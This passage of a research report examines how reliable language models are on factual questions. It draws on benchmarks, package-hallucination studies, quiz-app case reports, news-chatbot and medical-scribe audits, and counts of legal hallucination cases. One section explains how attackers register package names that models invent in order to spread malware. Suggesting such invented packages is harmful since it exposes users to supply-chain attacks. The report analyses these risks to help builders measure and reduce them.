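In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present a test of this instability, with 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve simple arithmetic or require the model to follow a strict rule.

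Each family consists of an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The model cannot use search or run code. To get credit for a family, it must answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for sixteen correct answers in total.

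GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of 18 models, with 97.8% of single attempts correct and credit for 92.4% of the families. The top five models earned credit for an average of 85.8% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, earned credit for 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%, and the weakest model for 18.6%.

The scores are far higher when one success in four attempts is enough. By that measure, twelve models that Kelly and colleagues picked to represent Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, puts the top twelve at 99.3% or more. So the models could nearly always do the task, but didn't do it on every attempt. Kim and colleagues use their rewording test to look for the same pattern in factual questions.

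Small error rates add up quickly over many answers. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets ten answers right is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so about 10% of ten-question quizzes would contain an error. At 93%, roughly Carbon's accuracy on the AA-Omniscience questions it attempted, more than half would contain one, though few quizzes are as hard as that test.

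Astra's results show that the independence assumption fails on this exam. If its errors were independent, a success rate of 97.8% per attempt would give sixteen out of sixteen on only about 70% of families. The actual figure was 92.4%, so the errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Trivia errors may be concentrated too, probably in obscure topics. In that case, more quizzes would be free of errors than the simple calculation predicts, but quizzes with errors would often have several.

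The exam is weak evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure looked absurd. People also get some of the questions wrong. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is below Astra's 97.8%.

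The exam also differs from a text quiz in that most of its questions include images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with images and 228 with text alone, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. No part of the exam is meant to test knowledge of obscure facts, so it is relevant to trivia mainly for its method. A builder who gets a good answer on one try learns that the model can answer the question, but would have to repeat it with varied wording to learn whether the model usually does.

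### Invented software packages

AA-Omniscience changed its questions after a year and Humanity's First Exam is new, so neither can show how error rates have changed on a fixed set of questions. A study of computer code comes closer to showing this. Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that does not exist. An attacker can then register that name, upload malicious code under it and wait for someone to follow the model's suggestion.

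In 2024 a team led by Joseph Spracklen measured how often 16 models invented package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same nearly 40,000 prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate was about the same as the lowest in 2024, which was 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. Models with downloadable weights showed the clearest improvement. They averaged 21.7% in 2024, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new study, had 4.80%.

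The comparison may even favor the newer models. Churilov's first versions of the study gave Haiku 4.62%. He then checked every name against the live registries and found that about a fifth of the supposed hallucinations were not hallucinations. Haiku's count fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Most of the false alarms were correct lines of code in which a real package goes by a slightly different name from the one in the registry. Spracklen's team published the 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo without these corrections, which might have lowered it too. Counting the errors properly took several versions of the study, even though a registry is a very clear answer key.

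GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package name but the lowest rate per prompt, with an invented package in 2.15% of its replies. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a reply without code cannot contain an invented package.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so a second model used as a validator would sometimes make the same error as the first. But an average pair of models shared only about 22% of the names that either one invented, so a validator from another company might still catch many of them. The danger is real but limited so far, since somebody registered about 1% of the invented names within roughly six months, and at least one of those registrations carried malware.

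These results do not contradict the large gains on AA-Omniscience. None of the five models Churilov tested is among the strongest of late 2026. Several are cheaper models, and GPT-5.4-mini ran on its lowest reasoning setting. His prompts also asked for working code, which gives a model less reason to abstain than instructions that recommend abstaining. The study is good evidence that newer models do not automatically invent fewer packages, but it does not show how the current leaders would do or how much searching the registry would help.

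### Topics and questions outside the tests

A model's overall score is a poor guide to its performance on particular topics, which is usually what a builder wants to know. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that applications requiring specialised knowledge need tests in their own field.

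The gap is even wider for trivia, because Jackson and colleagues chose topics of economic importance and deliberately avoided trivia-style knowledge. All of their questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. A model's score on tax law and Python libraries may reflect its general tendency to guess, but a builder can't use it to judge how well the model knows Brazilian football in the 1970s.

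Even within one subject, the source of the questions can change the result. Churilov used prompts from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help, and prompts written by a language model. All five models invented packages more often on the model-written prompts (4.8% to 5.4%) than on the Stack Overflow questions (2.3% to 3.1%). A builder whose users phrase their requests unusually could see a similar shift.

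More importantly, all of these tests supply their own questions, whereas in a quiz app the model writes them. The tests therefore cannot detect when a model writes a question that has two defensible answers or contains an error, such as asking what year someone won a prize they never won.

The history of AA-Omniscience suggests that good questions are hard to write. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative documents, and a separate step removed ambiguous ones. A year later, Artificial Analysis still found ambiguous and erroneous questions to revise. A quiz app that writes questions without source documents and has no revision step will probably produce more of them.

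A builder can measure the app's error rate most directly by checking a sample of its questions by hand, on the topics that players choose. The sample has to be fairly large. If a builder checks 100 randomly chosen questions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because an app with that rate would produce an error-free sample of 100 about one time in twenty.

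## Case reports from quiz and trivia apps

Quizaic, the quiz app that Atamel and Cohen built at Google, is the best-documented trivia product that depends on a language model. Its accuracy figures date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that Google has since replaced. The method used to measure accuracy is still worth studying, because every builder of a quiz app has to find out how many of its answers are wrong.

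### How Quizaic checked its questions

Cohen began the app in 2016 as a weekend project. It took its questions from the Open Trivia Database, a public collection of a few thousand multiple-choice questions in 25 to 30 fixed categories, all in English. Adding more by hand was tedious. In March 2023, as language models were spreading quickly, Cohen saw that they could write quizzes on any topic and in any language. The app first used Google's PaLM model and later its successors, Gemini Pro and the larger Gemini Ultra.

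According to ZenML's *Building and Testing a Production LLM-Powered Quiz Application*, a summary of the builders' talk, they prompted the model to act as a trivia expert, specified the topic, difficulty, language and number of questions, and included rules about accuracy and ambiguity. Adding more rules sometimes made the quizzes worse. Adding "in Swedish" produced a Swedish quiz, but putting those words in the wrong place made the model misinterpret the whole instruction. Because small changes could have large effects, the builders needed a way to measure whether a new prompt was better than the old one without checking every quiz by hand, which would have brought back the work they wanted to avoid.

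Atamel and Cohen therefore automated the check. Their slides use the question "Who was the first US president?", with the options Thomas Jefferson, Alexander Hamilton, George Washington and Bill Clinton. The code turns each option into an assertion, which the validator labels true or false. If the question is sound, only the Washington assertion should be labeled true. The code sends the assertions in batches to save time, and shuffles them so that their order doesn't influence the verdicts. Comparing the verdicts with the expected ones gives the quiz a confidence score.

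Judging each option separately can expose faults that checking only the marked answer would miss. A good validator returns "true" twice if two options are correct, and not at all if none is. The method can't detect a question that is too easy or unrelated to the chosen topic.

To test the validator, Atamel and Cohen ran it on OpenTrivia, whose answers they treated as correct. PaLM was right about 80% of the time and Gemini Ultra about 94%. They then applied the check to generated quizzes, where those from Gemini Pro scored 70% and those from Gemini Ultra 91%.

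All four figures come from ZenML's summary. The slides contain none of them, but report that the quizzes improved with each new model. Atamel was more reserved in a September 2024 interview with Visual Studio Magazine, saying that he and Cohen had used language models to measure quiz accuracy "with moderate success".

### What the 91% measured

The 91% figure comes from a validator rather than human checks, so the true accuracy could have been higher or lower. Suppose the validator judged 94% of good questions and 94% of bad ones correctly. It would then have rejected 6% of the good ones, and a batch with 96.6% correct questions would have scored 91%. If it rejected the same 6% of good questions but approved 64% of the bad ones, because it was prone to the same errors that produced them, a batch with only 90% correct questions would also have scored 91%.

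How good these percentages are also depends on whether they count questions or assertions, which ZenML's summary doesn't specify. Three of every four assertions are false, so a validator that always answered "false" would get 75% right. If the scores count assertions, PaLM's 80% was barely better than that. The 91% would also be less impressive, because a question with the wrong option marked produces two mismatches, one for the marked option and one for the correct option. If 9% of assertions failed to match and all the mismatches came in such pairs, 18% of the questions had a wrong answer key.

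The OpenTrivia test was probably easier than the validator's real job. People wrote OpenTrivia's wrong options deliberately, whereas a model presents the wrong answers in a generated quiz as true. A validator could therefore do well on OpenTrivia and still do badly on generated quizzes. A harder test would use generated questions that a person had already found to be wrong.

OpenTrivia's questions are also public and were probably in the models' training data. According to ZenML's summary, this is the likely reason that grounding with Google Search, surprisingly, brought no measurable gain in trivia accuracy. Search adds little when a model can already answer the questions without it. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit for obscure topics or recent events such as last week's football scores. According to the summary, the builders thought grounding would help with current events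 and private documents, and they still recommend it in their slides for greater accuracy.

*opentrivia-llm-testing*, a small test suite that Atamel published in June 2024, has the same weakness. It checks whether models can pick the right answer to OpenTrivia questions, which is a reasonable way to compare them cheaply. But a model can do well on it and still write bad questions.

### From wrong answers to spoiled quizzes

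If each question has a 91% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a ten-question quiz has a 39% chance (0.91^10) of being entirely correct. At Gemini Pro's 70%, the chance is under 3%. Errors probably cluster in obscure topics, in which case more quizzes would be error-free than under independence.

A validator can catch most of the wrong questions, but how many it catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose the app generates 1,000 questions, 90 of them wrong, and discards every question the validator rejects. If the validator is right 94% of the time on both correct and incorrect questions, and its errors are independent of the generator's, about 5 wrong questions and 855 correct ones get through. If it shares many of the generator's errors and catches only half the wrong questions, 45 of them get through.

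| | No validator | Independent errors | Catches only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 1,000 | 861 | 900 |
| Wrong questions among them | 90 | 5 | 45 |
| Share wrong | 9% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Ten-question quizzes with no error | 39% | 94% | 60% |

In both cases the validator throws away about 55 good questions, but the app can generate more in seconds. The wrong questions that remain are the bigger problem, and a builder cannot tell from the 94% in the OpenTrivia test which column applies. The third column is more plausible if the same model writes and checks the questions, so a validator from another company is the safer choice, as Churilov's results also suggest.

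Atamel and Cohen proposed running the check in the background and attaching the confidence score when it was ready. Players would not have to wait, but someone who started the quiz at once might reach a wrong question before the validator had checked it. They also proposed generating thousands of quizzes whenever the model or its version changed, and comparing the scores. This is in effect a private benchmark that uses the app's own harness. Building Quizaic showed its makers that newer models wrote better quizzes, but they had to construct a test to measure the improvement.

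### Failures that builders and players found

Other reports are less thorough, but they describe faults that the Quizaic figures don't show. In *Two problems*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the maker of a quiz app complained that its questions were too easy and sometimes false. The maker had prompted the model for a "high difficulty and lesser-known fact" and told it to cross-check the fact. The model still generated a question about the capital of Canada, and another about who played the lead in a well-known film, with four options that didn't include the right actor.

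No player can get such a question right, yet it passes every format check. If the model had no search tool, the instruction to cross-check could do little, because the model could only check the question against its own memory. Atamel and Cohen's four assertions would be more likely to catch the fault, since a good validator would mark all four actors as false. Another forum user suggested giving the model a text and asking for questions based only on that. The developer replied that this would make the app unworkable. An app that lets players choose any topic would indeed have to find a reliable text for each one first.

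Swift (2024), in *Hosting a genAI trivia night*, instead made the errors part of the game. He asked Claude for ten rounds of five questions, each with "a single, unambiguous correct answer", and did not check the results. After each round, teams could challenge any answer they thought the model had got wrong, and the hosts would look it up. If the model was wrong, or if other answers were equally good, the hosts re-marked the question for every team. If the model was right, or the hosts couldn't find a reliable source in time, the challengers lost a point.

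One challenge succeeded all evening. If the hosts used all 50 questions, that gives an error rate of 2%, which is best read as a minimum. A team that has lost a point on a question gains one if its challenge succeeds and loses another if it fails, so it should challenge only if it is more than 50% sure. A team whose wrong answer matches the model's has no reason to challenge, and nobody can object to an error on a subject that nobody in the room knows. Swift thought there were few hallucinations, and he may have been right, but his rules could not have revealed most of the ones that nobody suspected.

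He also misjudged the difficulty. The first set looked too easy, so he asked for harder questions, which turned out to be a bit too hard. He concluded that one can't judge how hard a question is while looking at the answer. A builder who skims generated questions with the answers beside them has the same problem, and seeing the answers that way may also make a false one more convincing.

Players of commercial games have no host to appeal to. In *Ability to challenge or report corrections for trivia content*, Rusnak asked the makers of the Nex Playground games console for a way to report errors in a trivia game with AI-generated content. He wrote that wrong content slipped through despite the game's checks. He suggested giving each question a unique identifier and a QR code that would open a report form with the question already filled in. This design is especially sensible for generated content,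 because the next player who chooses the same topic may get different questions, so a complaint that "the football quiz was wrong" would be almost impossible to trace.

Players may report errors on easy questions as well as obscure ones. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz competition in which systems built on language models answered more than 90% of questions correctly, well above human performance. But GPT-4o often answered "torch" to a question that 67% of people got right, whose answer was "lantern". An app's builder might not think to check questions that seem this easy, and a player would find the mistake hard to forgive.

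Some failures don't involve factual errors. Devaskar, in *Make any quiz with AI in 30 seconds*, describes Quizzy, a free quiz site that avoids paying for model calls by having users paste its prompt into whatever chatbot they already have, then paste the reply back. Devaskar's eight-year-old son tried it and copied the reply before the chatbot had finished writing. He got an error message because the incomplete JSON was invalid.

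Devaskar fixed this by asking for each question on a separate line, so that an incomplete reply yields a shorter quiz. A repair program removes the chatbot's greetings and adds any missing closing brackets. Both changes address the format, and he describes no check of whether the answers are true. Such a check would be harder to design here because each user may bring a different model. For the same reason, the builder can't follow Atamel and Cohen's advice to pin the model version.

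Bentley, the most experienced of these reporters, works in quizbowl, a team competition in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. In *AI Question Writing Guide*, published in February 2026 by the American quizbowl organisation PACE, he tells writers to verify every piece of information that comes from a model. He finds it especially frustrating when a fascinating opening clue suggested by a model turns out to be invented. Quizbowl questions begin with their hardest clues, so writers want little-known facts there. Asking for citations makes checking easier, but models can invent those too.

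Bentley also describes faults that a fact-check would miss. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a decent question about the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster as shown in film and television, but ended it by asking for a film when the answer was the disaster itself. ChatGPT 5.2 began two questions on Eleanor of Aquitaine with so much context that many players would have known the answer immediately. Bentley trusts models more when they extract clues from an article he has supplied. Stronger models have come out since he wrote, and he expected parts of his guide to become outdated quickly.

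His guide also describes Claude finding an error in a question from PACE's 2025 championship. He had asked it to check the question, and he agreed the error was real. He couldn't recall any protest about the question. A similar check a year earlier had missed the error, possibly because he had given the model a whole set of questions at once. So questions written and edited by people also contain errors, and even expert players at a national tournament can miss them. Complaints are a poor measure of accuracy whether a person or a model wrote the question.

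None of these reports gives an error rate that a builder could apply to another app. People tend to write about a failure because it is striking, they seldom record how many questions they looked at, and they can't count the errors they missed. But a case report can show a kind of failure that a test designer had not thought of, such as a child copying half a reply, which few benchmarks would have included.

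### Studies that counted faulty questions

Measuring an error rate requires people to check a known number of questions. The most careful study to do this is *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), which built a public health test for the UK Health Security Agency from 687 government guidance documents. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, one passage at a time and asked for two questions on it, each with one correct option and six wrong ones. They used a second model call to remove questions that looked faulty. Experts then reviewed a random sample of 800 questions from the final set of about 8,000.

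They judged about 5.5% of the questions invalid or ambiguous (margin of error 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, the marked answer was acceptable but another option was just as good, so probably well under 3% of the questions had a false answer key. A player who picks the other good option still loses a point unfairly. At this rate, about 43% of ten-question quizzes would contain at least one invalid or ambiguous question, if faults are independent.

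Even experts find it hard to agree on such faults. When two of them reviewed the same 150 questions from an early version of the process, they gave the same verdict on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.39. Harris and colleagues had a third expert help settle the disagreements. Much of the difficulty was in deciding whether a tempting wrong option was actually a second correct answer. The same uncertainty applies when a language model validates questions, so some of its "errors" may be reasonable differences of judgement.

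About 16% of the early questions were faulty. The filter would have cut that to about 8%, but only by flagging 44% of the questions. These figures imply that out of 100 questions it would have removed 11 or 12 of the 16 faulty ones and more than 30 good ones. The filter was therefore much less accurate than the validator in the Quizaic arithmetic, at 94%. Harris and colleagues could accept losing good questions because they could generate more. They gained more from a better prompt and a newer generating model, after which the filter flagged only about 8% of questions.

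The figure is much higher in the data science study, where about two thirds of the generated questions fell short of the instructors' objectives, even though the prompt contained the lecture notes. The instructors usually asked for at least 15 questions to choose five. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* lists twelve kinds of fault, and only three involve falsehood: outright mistakes, invented concepts and false assumptions. One question, for example, assumed that a suggested order of steps was the only correct one.

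Another three kinds leave the player unsure what the question means or which answer is best. Students asked for the cost function used to train a common statistical model could defend both "log likelihood function" and "cross-entropy function". The remaining six make the question too easy. One question named the section "What is Spark?" and asked for the name of the software it described. In another, the correct option was several times as long as the others. A third offered "the mean of each column" and "the average of each column" as separate options, so a student who didn't know the answer could still rule out both because they mean the same thing.

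The study doesn't include counts of each fault, but it suggests that a model that produces many bad questions can still be useful if somebody selects the good ones. Students averaged 89% on a quiz after a week with the selected practice questions and 73% after a week without any. But the two weeks covered different material, so the practice may not explain the whole difference.

In a newer study, *A Cross-Disciplinary Study Evaluating the Effectiveness of GenAI created Multiple Choice Questions*, Perich and Rajasekhar (2026) replace the human reviewers with software. They work for the textbook company zyBooks and tested its question-writing tool. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 1,252 questions from sections of computing, mathematics and data science textbooks. An automatic checker tested each question for common writing flaws, and another model judged whether it matched the section's learning objectives.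 By these checks, 77.7% of the questions were "classroom ready" and only 0.6% needed a full rewrite.

Those figures are weak evidence that the answers are correct. The checker's accuracy category has just two tests, one for absolute words such as "always" and one for more than one correct option. Neither directly checks whether the marked answer is right. A question that fails only one test still counts as acceptable, so one with two correct options could be rated classroom ready. The comparison with 313 questions written by subject experts is more informative. The generated questions failed on clarity less often than the experts' questions (2.5% against 5.3%), but they failed the accuracy tests more often (the experts' rate was 1.1%).

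| Study | Who judged | Share at fault | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | Experts | 5.5% | A wrong answer, an unanswerable question or an equally good second option |
| *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* | Instructors | About 67% | Anything short of the teaching objectives, including triviality |
| Perich and Rajasekhar | Software | 22.3% | Two or more flaws in the writing, or a mismatch with the learning objectives |

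The figures differ by a factor of twelve mainly because the studies counted different things, and none of the figures is a hallucination rate. All three studies gave the model the source text, which a closed-book trivia app does not do, so the faults they found are mostly failures of question writing. An app that relies on the model's memory would also have errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. But all three studies used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so current models would probably write fewer faulty questions from the same material.

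Different faults also need different repairs. Giving the model search results or a reliable text can help with false answers, but Harris and colleagues' results show that questions can still be ambiguous when the model has the right text, so the builder needs to check every option. To fix trivial questions, the builder needs a better prompt or records of how many players get each question right.

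Checking by hand has limits too. Harris and colleagues asked five people who were not public health specialists to answer 600 of their questions using a search engine, spending about two minutes on each question. They scored 88%, when the best possible score was about 97% because some questions were ambiguous. Somebody who quickly looks up answers on an unfamiliar subject would probably make a similar number of mistakes. Even careful correction leaves some errors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined samples from several Icelandic test sets, including one in which people had verified and corrected questions written by a language model. That set was far better than those made without human involvement, but the reviewers still found faulty questions in it.

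## Audits and incidents of factual error in deployed products

Few people other than their makers and players have examined quiz apps, but products with larger audiences have drawn outside scrutiny through audits and incidents. In an audit, someone gives a working product a known set of questions or tasks and judges the results. An incident is a single error that becomes public because someone notices it, usually after it has done some harm.

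### Four chatbots on the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web. The organisers took the questions from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers in 14 languages. Journalists from the participating broadcasters, 271 in all, judged the answers without knowing which product each answer came from.

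The journalists rated every answer on its accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether it separated opinion from fact, and on whether the product had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. An issue counted as significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that "could materially mislead the reader". The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

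Far fewer than 45% of the answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Even an answer with a true claim could fail on sourcing if it had no link or if the linked page did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant issue in 20% of answers. Some of these errors were outdated facts, as when ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as pope five weeks after his death.

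Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three products. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Its problems were mostly with sources. Excluding quotations, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant accuracy problems, at 14%, and ChatGPT the highest, at 20%. Gemini did worse on quotations, with significant errors in a fifth of its answers that contained them. With quotations included, the four products had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

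The choice of questions had a large effect. The share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one on whether Trump was starting a trade war. Most quiz questions are more like the World Cup one. The overall figure would have been higher if the audit had included more questions about fast-moving stories and fewer about settled facts.

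The results may also depend on who judged the answers. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions and the BBC in 37%, although both tested the same products in English during the same few weeks. The BBC's figure includes some extra questions of its own, and its journalists may have been more lenient. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. The products' names were hidden so that journalists could not favour one chatbot over another, but they could still have judged all of them harshly. The study did not include human-written answers for comparison.

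The results can be roughly compared with an earlier BBC test from December 2024. The share of answers in the BBC's samples with significant issues fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the international study. Part of that fall may reflect easier questions, because the international study had to settle its questions further in advance and was less likely to include breaking news. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers.

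The 2025 study tested ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so its results are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The old figures still circulate, sometimes inaccurately. For example, tuenews' *AI often gives incorrect answers* (August 2026) wrongly cites the study as finding that chatbots invent up to 40% of their messages.

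### The same questions every day

In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began an audit in which it asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October and covers ten weeks. Fact checkers annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The fact checkers scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

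Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports on a test of five models. Its headline is harsher than the findings, which Full Fact calls mixed. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

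Full Fact also found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Asking the same questions every day is a good way to find such failures. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in five, auditors who ask it only once have an 80% chance of missing the problem. Repetition does not reveal why an answer changed, which could be because of randomness in the model, different search results or an update to the product. The audit also still covers only 22 questions.

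The charity's earlier work in 2026 gives a much worse impression of chatbots. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* refers to a trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The charity has also reported that the chatbot Grok mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an incident in Tel Aviv. Judging a fresh rumour or an unfamiliar video is harder than stating an established rule, so the harder questions probably explain most of the difference.

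### Medical notes in Ontario

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes a medical note from it. The note should contain only what the recording supports.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved AI scribes from 20 companies. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. The auditors reviewed those judgements and found that all 20 approved scribes had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine added information that nobody in the recording had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least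 one of their two notes.

These figures count products, and the share of faulty notes is lower. Of the 17 scribes that missed mental health details, six did so in both notes and 11 in only one, so the omission affected 23 of the 40 notes (58%), compared with 85% of the products. The nine scribes that made things up may have done so in nine to 18 notes. With more recordings, the share of products with at least one error would rise, because each product would have more chances to make one.

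The test may have made the scribes look better than they were. Companies generated the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited. But the test took place before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and the products have probably improved since.

The errors had little influence on which companies won approval. Accuracy of the notes made up 4% of the score, while a company's presence in Ontario made up 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a company could have scored zero on it and still qualified. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum thresholds but rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy more weight.

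The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). This is reasonable, since the auditors did not report harm to any patient from these notes, and a doctor who reads a note soon after the appointment can correct it. But the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked the note, and a missing detail is easy to overlook. Checking also takes some of the time a scribe is supposed to save.

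### Who bears the cost

An early legal precedent involves the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full fare and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the claim because its policy excluded claims after travel.

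British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements and that the correct policy was on a page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

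The decision matters for liability, but it is poor evidence about language models. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, so its reply may have been scripted. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot built on a language model. But Moffatt waited 15 months for the money and had to bring a case to get it, which most people would probably not do for a sum of that size.

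Users have less recourse when false advice comes from a general chatbot than when it comes from a company's own. The British consumer group Which? found that Copilot falsely told people they were always entitled to a full refund if their flight was cancelled or delayed. A passenger who relied on this could hardly hold the airline to it, because the airline never said it.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined another lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In the same article, Judge Linda Kevins of New York warns that such filings waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and may damage the reputations of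 judges falsely credited with the bogus opinions.

Most of the people caught in the United States have no lawyer, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison quotes. They use free or cheap AI tools because they cannot afford legal help, and damage their own cases. Professionals make the same mistake. In *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), guestposter quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, apparently from an AI-written answer to a web search.

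### Why incident counts are not error rates

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, wrote about it. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It would be easy to conclude that models had become much less reliable, but a count of incidents depends on more than the error rate:

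recorded incidents = uses × error rate × share of errors that someone detects and records

The number of reported incidents can triple even as the error rate halves. Suppose people draft 100,000 court filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts expose a quarter of those. That produces 500 incidents. If people draft 300,000 filings with AI the next year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts expose half of those, there are 1,500 incidents.

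Nobody knows how many people used AI in real filings or how many false citations went unnoticed, so the rate of false citations cannot be calculated. Charlotin acknowledges on his site that his database tracks only decisions in which AI-generated errors came up, not all fake citations. An invented case usually enters it only if the filer misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, and it appears in a decision that Charlotin finds. His coverage of the United States is better because court records there are more accessible, so the database cannot show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

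The quarterly figures are more informative than the running total, which can never fall. They declined during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter, though recent cases may still be missing.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He may be right, especially since AI use in law seems to have grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But the survey covers law students working at firms, while most people in the database represent themselves. Lawyers may also have learned to check citations, and judges may have tired of writing about them. Some errors, such as a weak argument that harms the client, are harder to detect than a fake case.

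Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That is plausible for the cases courts have exposed, but the database cannot show how many the courts missed.

The breakdown of cases has the same limitation. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker*, places 64% of his 100 entries in a category for people without lawyers and 18% in one for lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that these shares do not show who makes more errors, because that depends on how many people in each group use AI. Some entries are also only suspected cases of AI use.

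What counts as one incident also varies. The OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), a single entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, covers the whole Ontario audit, which found faults in 20 products. The entry exists because auditors looked for those faults.

An audit can measure an error rate because the auditors know how many answers they judged, but the rate applies only to the questions they chose. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools with document search hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. One can't multiply those rates by the number of legal searches to estimate how many false citations reach a court, because lawyers' ordinary questions may be easier than the study's and lawyers catch some errors before filing.

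### Tracing an error to its cause

An audit of a finished product tests the model, its harness, the pages that its search finds and the interface all together.

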